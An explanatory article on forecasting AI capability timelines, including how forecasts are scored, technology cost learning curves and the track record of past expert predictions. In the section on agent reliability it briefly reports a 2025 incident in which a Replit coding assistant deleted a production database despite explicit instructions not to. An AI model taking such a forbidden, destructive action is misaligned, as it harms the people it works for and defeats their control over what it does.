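# Forecasting when AI capabilities will arrive: methods, track records and analogies to other technologies

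## What a forecast of an AI breakthrough says and how it is scored

A timeline forecast gives either a single date for when a milestone will arrive or a probability for each of several dates. The milestone must be worded so that other people can tell whether it has happened. In AI, milestones range from a score on a particular test to machines that could do most paid work. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these forecasts, so it matters exactly what a forecaster has claimed and how anyone could check it.

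Computer programming is a useful running example because progress there is fast and researchers measure it more closely than most other kinds of work. People usually ask when AI will write code that can be trusted in production, meaning in software that customers or staff depend on, as opposed to a prototype. Answering that question requires forecasting three separate dates.

### First demonstration, dependable performance, adoption

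An AI system first has to do the work at least once, even if only inside the company that built it. Later, perhaps much later, a system becomes production-ready, meaning it does the work dependably, with an error rate and an amount of human checking that the job allows. Organisations then have to start relying on it, which means changing how they review code, who is responsible for mistakes and what they pay people to do.

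In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to affect society measurably. They point out that computer scientists mostly forecast the capability and economists mostly forecast the economic effects. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

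Their scheme goes straight from capability to deployment. For code, a forecast should date dependability separately, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason. AI agents, which carry out tasks through many steps on their own, are typically graded by the share of benchmark tasks they get right. That average hides much of what an employer would want to know. An agent that always fails on the same identifiable tenth of its tasks is easy to work with because people can keep those tasks for themselves, but if it fails on a random tenth, people have to check all its work. The average also doesn't distinguish a badly formatted answer from a deleted file.

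Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure four aspects of AI agents' reliability: whether they give the same result on repeated runs, whether they withstand small changes in wording or tools, whether their stated confidence matches their success, and how bad their failures are. Across 14 models released over 18 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only modestly. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a later summary from the same project, extends the period to 24 months and reports that reliability still lagged behind accuracy, with barely any gain on open-ended tasks. The gap differed between the project's two benchmarks, so its size can't be assumed to hold for programming.

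An AI system can be capable of a successful demonstration but too unreliable for work that must succeed every time. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 80% of runs, independently each time. Over five runs, the chance of at least one success, which is enough for a demonstration, is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. The chance that all five runs succeed, as they would have to for a monthly payroll, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

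People also sometimes rely on an AI system before it is dependable. Rabanser and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding assistant deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

The most common measure of AI coding ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, however quickly the model works, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of the best models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had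 reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A 50% horizon is much closer to first demonstration than to dependable use. METR publishes no 99% horizon because, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends look alike. Its tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own internal work, though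 the two sets of tasks are quite different.

### Where forecasts come from

Forecasters draw on trends, expert judgement, resources and analogies, usually in some mixture.

Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. If a model's time horizon is 10 hours and the milestone is 160 hours, roughly a working month, the horizon must double four times. That takes two years at six months per doubling, or sixteen months at four. The rate may not hold, however, and a 160-hour horizon on a test may not reflect the capability people want to forecast.

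Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or ranges. Some organisers also ask superforecasters, people chosen for a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about world events. Resource models estimate when developers' inputs, such as money, researchers and computing power, will be enough for a given capability. Analogies use the history of another technology, such as electric power or the driverless car, as a guide to AI.

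Forecasts from any of these sources can take an inside or an outside view, a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as what today's coding models get wrong, which fixes are in progress and how long each might need. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores most of those details and looks at how long similar past efforts, called the reference class, took. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who plan from the inside view tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that earlier ones ran late. The outside view is meant to correct for that, but the resulting forecast depends on the reference class, and forecasters disagree about how to choose one. Trustworthy AI coding, for example, could be grouped with software tools, which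 spread in a few years, or with safety-critical automation, which has often taken decades.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability for an event with a clear yes-or-no outcome. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)² over all the questions, where p is the forecaster's probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses as a baseline.

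Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, she should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and she can't change it. The second term is zero only when she announces q, so overstating or understating the chance worsens her expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

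Take two invented forecasters, one confident and one cautious, who answer the same three questions about the end of some future year.

| Question | Confident | Cautious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has any AI system completed a month-long software project? | 95% | 70% | Yes |
| Has one completed such a project in ten runs out of ten? | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| Do most large banks release AI-written code without human review? | 90% | 40% | No |
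| **Mean Brier score** | **0.274** | **0.137** | |

The confident forecaster did better on both technical questions, with penalties of 0.0025 and 0.01 against the cautious forecaster's 0.09 and 0.16. But the confident forecaster's penalty on the question about banks was 0.81, more than the cautious forecaster's total for all three questions. That raised the confident forecaster's average above the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. If the banks had gone the other way, the confident forecaster would have had the better average, 0.0075 against 0.203, so the ranking of the two forecasters depended on this one question about adoption.

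Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. Even if 95%, 90% and 90% had been exactly the right probabilities, and the questions unrelated, the confident forecaster would have missed at least one of them about 23% of the time. But the questions are related, because a system that cannot finish the project once cannot finish it ten times in a row, and one surprise about the pace of progress can change several answers at once. Thirty questions about AI in the same year therefore provide much less evidence than thirty unrelated questions.

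Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a forecaster called 80% likely, about 80% should occur. Calibration needs to be reported separately because, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes, a forecaster who separates likely from unlikely events well can earn a good Brier score while being overconfident. For example, a forecaster who always says 95% or 5% and is right 85% of the time scores about 0.138, only slightly worse than the 0.128 they would have scored by saying 85% or 15%. But a manager who used those forecasts to decide whether to drop human review would have planned for errors one time in twenty and met them about one time in seven. Good calibration alone doesn't prove skill, since anyone can be calibrated about coin flips by always saying 50%.

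Brier scores also depend on the difficulty of the questions, which can be mistaken for skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a 2025 benchmark of AI forecasters, warns about raw Brier scores at different lead times. An event that is wide open a week ahead may be almost settled some hours before, so later forecasts score better without any gain in judgement. The benchmark therefore compares each forecast with the prediction market's at the same moment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a different distortion, using 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only those base rates averages about 0.149. Perfect foresight on every rare event improves that only to 0.125, and so does a modest edge on the 50% questions. Breakthroughs are often rare in any given year, so someone who predicts them well could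 have only a slightly better average score.

Many AI forecasts give a range for a quantity. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The span from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% range, so over many such forecasts, about 60% of the results should fall inside the range. The share that does is called coverage. If coverage is only 30%, the ranges are too narrow. Very wide ranges contain nearly every result but aren't useful, so it is worth considering width as well as coverage.

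Cotra's range extends 9 hours below the median and 16 above, but it is nearly even in ratios, at factors of 1.6 and 1.7. That is sensible for a quantity that grows by doubling, where 12 hours and 48 hours are equally bad misses from 24. Errors in waiting times should also be measured as ratios. A forecast of 5 years for something that took 10 and a forecast of 20 years for something that took 25 are both five years off, but the first is wrong by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of only 1.25. The ratio can be computed only after the event has happened. Until then, forecasters can compute only a minimum error, which grows each year.

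### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser, at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned little of value from past forecasting exercises, and most of the obstacles he lists apply directly to AI.

Few such forecasts have come due. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement included questions reaching 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had resolved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) mentions a bet on autonomous vehicles that Lee made with a friend in 2010, which came due in March 2026.

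Many forecasts are hard to score even after their dates have passed, because their wording is vague. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks what accuracy counts as reliable. The word "trusted" in a forecast about code raises the same problem. Another 1964 forecast was that a central store of data would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the decade in which that came true could depend on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much more precise. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check years later, when the statistics the forecaster had in mind no longer exist or two sources disagree.

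A forecast should also state the forecaster's confidence, which older forecasters seldom put into numbers. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Similarly, "probably by 2030" can be scored only if the forecaster says how probable. If they gave even odds and 2030 passes without the milestone, that alone doesn't mean the forecast failed.

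When forecasts are not scored, people argue from the examples they remember, which tend to be the bold ones. A confident promise that came to nothing makes a better story than a dull forecast that came roughly true. What the examples seem to show also depends on who chooses them. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

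Finally, many forecasts are conditional. A forecast of "ten years, if the government pays for it" is neither right nor wrong if the government does not pay, and a forecaster who did not state the condition can always add it afterwards. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions and to write the condition down, because an official cannot tell from a bare 20% chance whether a different policy would change it. They also note that forecasts affect what they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips but became a schedule that the whole industry worked to, so it is hard to count its success purely as foresight.

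### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single body of evidence avoids all of these difficulties, though backtests come closest for numerical forecasts. A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, using only what was known at the time, and measures the errors, often across dozens of technologies. It works for quantities with a long record, such as cost, but does not show whether AI behaves like the technologies in the sample. Reviews of older expert forecasts show how often and in which direction people erred, but only for predictions clear enough to judge.

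Case histories of fusion or driverless cars can show how a delay came about but not how likely delays are, because writers pick famous cases and usually know the outcome before they choose. Controlled tests of forecasting by analogy can show that a procedure improved accuracy on the problems the researchers set, but these tend to be smaller than forecasting the arrival of a new technology.

A resource model makes its author's assumptions explicit, so a reader can see how far the forecast date moves when one changes. But it does not prove that more computing power will produce a given ability. Surveys of AI researchers record what specialists believe and how their beliefs shift. Agreement among researchers is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Sarma and colleagues stress, nobody yet has a track record on human-level AI, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry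 over to it.

Scored forecasts of recent AI progress are the most directly relevant evidence, and the best check on whether forecasters have predicted progress that was too slow or too fast. However, they mostly span a year or two, so a run of misses in one direction may reflect an unusual period. Trials of AI coding tools cover actual work, including the checking and repair that benchmarks leave out. But they show how dependable particular models were for particular developers, and the models have usually changed by the time the results appear.

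## How well past trends predict the cost and performance of technologies

Most backtests of technology trends use the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, because researchers can track it for decades and compare it across very different products. They usually extrapolate this cost using either Moore's law or Wright's law.

### Progress with time and progress with production

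Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, which he later estimated as about once every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The cost t years from now is p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is today's cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when cost is falling. At μ = −0.10, cost falls by about 10% a year and halves roughly every seven years.

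In 1936, Theodore Wright found that the cost of aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubled. Economists call that percentage the learning rate. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^ω, where x is cumulative production and ω is negative, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^ω. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23%.

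In Moore's law, progress depends only on time, although chip makers needed ever more researchers to sustain it. Under Wright's law, progress slows if production does. The two laws often give the same forecast because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = ωr if cumulative production grows at a constant rate r. For solar modules, r was about 0.32 a year, so cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years. With ω = −0.38, this gives μ = −0.12, almost exactly the yearly trend that Lafond and colleagues measured from prices alone.

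Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They dropped a formula that combined time and production because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on years not used to fit it. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast well.

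Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison between Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using actual future production in its forecasts, but it did only slightly better. When one law was badly wrong about a technology, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. For forecasting cost in a given year, Moore's law is simpler and nearly as accurate, and it doesn't require a separate forecast of production.

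The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters more when production growth is about to change. If growth in cumulative solar production slowed from 0.32 to 0.10 a year, Wright's law would predict that module prices fall by less than 4% a year, while Moore's law would still predict about 11%. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs to know which law is right, but Lafond and colleagues stress that the data do not show this, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

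### A backtest on 53 technologies

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong a trend is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift. They used the natural logarithm of cost, y, because equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage changes. Each year's value is the previous year's plus a constant drift and a random shock:

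y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, measures how noisy the technology's progress is. In this model, a price that jumps does not tend to return to its old trend line, so the forecast starts from the latest price. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond added τ times the average yearly change over the past m years.

Two things make such a forecast wrong. The shocks of the coming τ years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because it comes from only m noisy yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the mistake by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

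error variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term is the larger one whenever the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back.

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by about 10% a year (μ = −0.10) for 15 years, with K = 0.15. The median forecast for its cost in ten years is e^(−1), or 37%, of today's cost. The error variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/15), or 0.375, so the standard deviation is about 0.61 in logs, which is a factor of 1.8 in either direction. The chance that the cost doesn't fall at all is about 5%, because that would require an error of at least 1.0 in logs, or 1.6 standard deviations.

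The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the error in a forecast date. At an average rate of progress of 0.10 a year, a standard deviation of 0.61 equals about six years of progress. If the cost is forecast to reach 37% of today's level in ten years, it could plausibly take five years or sixteen.

Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula against past data. They started with 66 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer memory and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

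Errors grew with the forecasting horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this persistence, θ, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors at horizons from one to twenty years. The correction considerably widens the forecast range in the worked example.

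| Cost after ten years, as a share of today's | Simple formula | With θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 37% | 37% |
| Standard deviation (in logs) | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 95% range | 11% to 122% | 7% to 183% |
| Chance of no improvement | 5% | 11% |

However, they chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors. Their estimates of θ from each technology's own price history averaged only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. How errors grow with time is therefore better established than their exact size.

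The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

A more serious limitation is how Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies. They used each technology's whole price history to judge whether it was improving, which no forecaster at the time could have done. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, crude oil and ethanol. The error ranges therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and probably understate the risk for one whose early progress is about to stop.

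### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond compared three energy sources whose costs followed very different trends. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, but after inflation it was about the same in 2013 as in 1890. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. The coal figures cover only fuel and the solar figures only modules, so they don't show which source produces the cheapest electricity.

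Starting from the 2013 price, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for persistence, that chance would have been closer to 1%. Their median forecast for 2023 works out to $0.30 a watt in 2013 dollars, or about $0.39 in 2023 dollars. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, give the actual 2023 price as $0.31, which is about a fifth below the median and well within the forecast range. This is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but it covers only one technology.

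The method estimates a technology's rate of improvement from its past prices, but it doesn't explain why solar power became cheap and nuclear power didn't. In the late 1950s, when both were new, neither had a price record, so anyone predicting which would improve faster would have had to rely on something else, most likely experts.

### Trends against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared specialists' and models' forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The specialists had given cost ranges in earlier years, and the researchers produced the other forecasts from past data, using four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore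 wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen.

The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to that cost for five of the six technologies. But both approaches underestimated progress, with medians above the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would also have made the errors related. They caution that the comparison covers few technologies, looks at most ten years ahead and does not show that models are better in general, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, one of the research centres involved.

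Experts have greatly underestimated how fast the costs of wind power and batteries would fall. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, surveyed wind experts in 2015. By 2019–20, costs had fallen below even the low estimates to which the experts gave a 10% probability. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that by 2020 experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what they had predicted five years earlier. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks that pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024.

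Experts sometimes overestimate progress too. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Extrapolating a trend would not have entirely eliminated the wind forecasters' error, because Berkeley Lab puts the learning rate for onshore wind in the preceding five years at two to four times its long-run average. The experts' more general problem may be overconfidence. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030 across ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' earlier ranges had often failed to include the actual outcome.

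### When the learning rate changes

The fall in space launch costs stopped and later resumed. Terzi and Nicoli collected data on 4,405 launches and found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 by the early 1970s, in 2024 dollars. It then stayed flat or rose slightly until the early 1990s, before falling to $3,868 by 2025. A forecast that extrapolated the 1960s trend would have been far too optimistic for two decades, while one based on the 1970s and 1980s would have missed the later fall.

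Their learning rate for the whole period is 21%, but that combines 17% during the Cold War with 44% afterwards. A curve they fitted to data up to 2015 underestimated how fast costs would fall over the next ten years. They also found that costs within a single family of rockets fell by only about 6% per doubling. Over the past three decades, most of the decline came from customers moving to cheaper rockets. A smooth industry-wide curve can therefore depend on new designs continuing to arrive, and a company that keeps making the old design may see little of the improvement.

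People who agree on the learning rate can still disagree about what counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examined this for two types of electrolyser. The older alkaline type had about 23 gigawatts of installed capacity, and the newer proton-exchange type had about 1 gigawatt. Atouife and Jenkins assumed a 20% learning rate throughout and asked what it would take to cut the cost of the newer type's core component, the stack, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt.

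If the cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, halving it takes a little over three doublings. If the newer type learns only from its own production, the doublings start from about 1 gigawatt, and halving the cost requires 9 gigawatts of new capacity and about $3 billion of spending. If both types share one learning curve, the doublings start from about 24 gigawatts and require about $60 billion. The two spending estimates differ by a factor of twenty even though they use the same learning rate. For a more ambitious target of $100 per kilowatt, the estimates are $41 billion if the newer type learns separately and more than $890 billion if the types share a curve.

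Neither assumption is clearly wrong, since the two types use different materials but their manufacturers may share some knowledge. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several versions of the model and checking whether a decision is still sound under all of them. The error formula can't replace this check because it measures only the noise around a curve the forecaster has already chosen.

### Asking experts about the technology instead of its future cost

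New technologies have too little history for a reliable learning curve, and experts have a poor record of forecasting costs directly. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) instead ask experts to rate two features of a technology as it is now: how complex it is to design and build, and how much each project has to be adapted to its site. Earlier research found that complex, heavily customised technologies, such as nuclear plants, tend to have low learning rates, while simple, standardised ones, such as solar modules, tend to have high rates. The ratings can therefore indicate a plausible range of learning rates for a new technology.

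The cost of geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, is hard to predict from past trends. Mueller and colleagues listed all 514 plants built since 1950 and found costs for 206. Worldwide, costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity (90% confidence interval 3% to 41%). Developers had used the best sites first, and what a drilling crew learned in one place often didn't apply in another. In the United States, where many projects share similar geology and can draw on the oil and gas industry, costs fell by about 18% per doubling.

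Eleven experts then rated two newer kinds of geothermal plant that are meant to work in more places. On a scale from 1 to 3, they rated both as needing about as much customisation as existing plants (2.4 and 2.2, against 2.4) and as somewhat more complex (2.5 and 2.4, against 2.0). Mueller and colleagues conclude that rapid worldwide cost declines are unlikely. The International Energy Agency, relying on direct expert forecasts, had projected cost falls of up to 80% by 2035.

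It is too early to know who is right about geothermal power. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier test of the rating method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), in which the projected ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. That is encouraging, but the test covered three technologies whose outcomes were already known, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones.

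### Which AI forecasts these results support

The backtests are most useful for forecasting the cost of something AI can already do. Once an agent can fix a certain kind of software bug, the price per fix is a unit cost like those in the databases. A forecaster could extrapolate that price to estimate when it will be cheaper to have one agent write code and several others check it than to pay for a programmer's time.

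Such a forecast needs wide margins, because the fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample were also the noisiest. Their fitted line implies a noise level K of about 0.40 for a cost that falls by 0.50 a year in logs, or roughly 40%. With only three yearly changes on record, the simple formula gives a median cost after five years of 8% of today's, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 in logs, a factor of more than four either way. But progress is so fast that this error equals only about three years of progress, compared with six in the slower example, so the date of reaching a price target can be easier to predict even though the price itself is harder.

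These studies are much less informative about when an ability will first appear. A cost record begins only after someone has made and priced the product, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data. Extrapolating AI time horizons avoids this problem, but forecasters still have to judge which horizon corresponds to the milestone. It is also unclear whether a coding agent improves with all AI development or mainly with work on code, which is the same question on which the two electrolyser models differed.

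There is less evidence on performance than on cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes one test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the forecast intervals. However, the test period was short, the trend is unusually regular, and transistor counts have no fixed upper limit.

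A benchmark score can't exceed 100%. An agent whose score rises from 40% to 60% in a year can repeat that gain only twice before reaching the limit, so a forecaster has to assume how progress will slow. One option is to assume that the failure rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year, from 60% to 40% to about 27%. Another is to assume equal yearly steps in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, which gives an S-shaped curve. Both fit the two known scores exactly, and their forecasts for the next year differ by only four points, at 73% and 77%. But the S-shaped curve reaches 99% about five years after the 60% score, while the constant-proportion curve takes about nine. For anyone waiting for code they can trust without checking, that difference matters more than the noise in either trend. Backtests on the cost of solar modules and chemicals can't show which curve to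 use.

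## How accurate older expert forecasts of technology and AI turned out to be

When an ability has no cost record to extrapolate, forecasters usually rely on experts. Researchers have checked several collections of old expert predictions against what happened and found hit rates from 14% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers chose and graded the predictions.

### Reviews of old technology forecasts

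In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the judges used a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 2 meaning "Okay" and 3 meaning "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business and direct-to-home satellite broadcasts were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

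Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive in time. Muehlhauser favours that reading because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply chances of up to 83%, and presumably gave the main hundred better chances than that. If so, they were extremely overconfident. But they also wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, and many of the items are vague.

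Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, looked at predictions Americans made during those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made no difference.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method and how far ahead it looked, were related to its accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

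Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were most accurate about when an event would happen, while expert forecasts were most accurate about whether it would happen at all. A manager could therefore reasonably trust experts who say AI agents will someday maintain a company's software, but put much less weight on the year they name.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a far more favourable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory. They extracted 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published or written in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0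 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

| Review | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | Came true or was on its way | Under half |
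| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with various horizons | Happened within 30% of the time horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | Built and tested, on sale or in use by 2020 | 76% average, with partial credit |

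The reviews agree more about which technologies are easiest to predict. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half of those in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

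Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities rising. Steady progress was a less reliable guide in other fields. According to Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, projecting the historic pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

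### Why the hit rates differ

Kott and Perconti measured whether a technology was available by the forecast date, while Fye and colleagues measured whether forecasters got the timing roughly right. Suppose someone predicted in 1998 that a device would be available in 2020. If it went on sale in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true because the device existed by the deadline, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because 2005 falls before their window of about 2013 to 2027. If it went on sale in 2024, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as false, and Fye and colleagues would count it as a success.

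Small changes in a grading rule can also change the result. Under Albright's rule, a forecast that seven judges rated "Okay" and one rated "Not Yet" would average 2.125 and fail. Kott and Perconti report that 81% of their statements scored at least 0.5, but their figures give 73% if "half true" doesn't count as accurate. They get 89% by counting every statement that pointed to a research direction that was still active and had made significant progress. That standard is useful for choosing research projects, but it gives credit for technologies that didn't yet exist. In a 2025 summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, they describe accuracy as "76% or better", depending on the definition.

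A forecaster's score can depend even more on who grades the predictions than on the grading rules. The futurist Ray Kurzweil judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009, or 78%, to be entirely correct. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded several futurists strictly, gave Kurzweil 7%. They may not have graded the same predictions, so leniency may not explain the whole gap.

Vague forecasts leave more to the grader's judgment. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague, but their graders still had to guess what some forecasters had meant. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". This made the forecasts easier to grade, but it means the 76% figure can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

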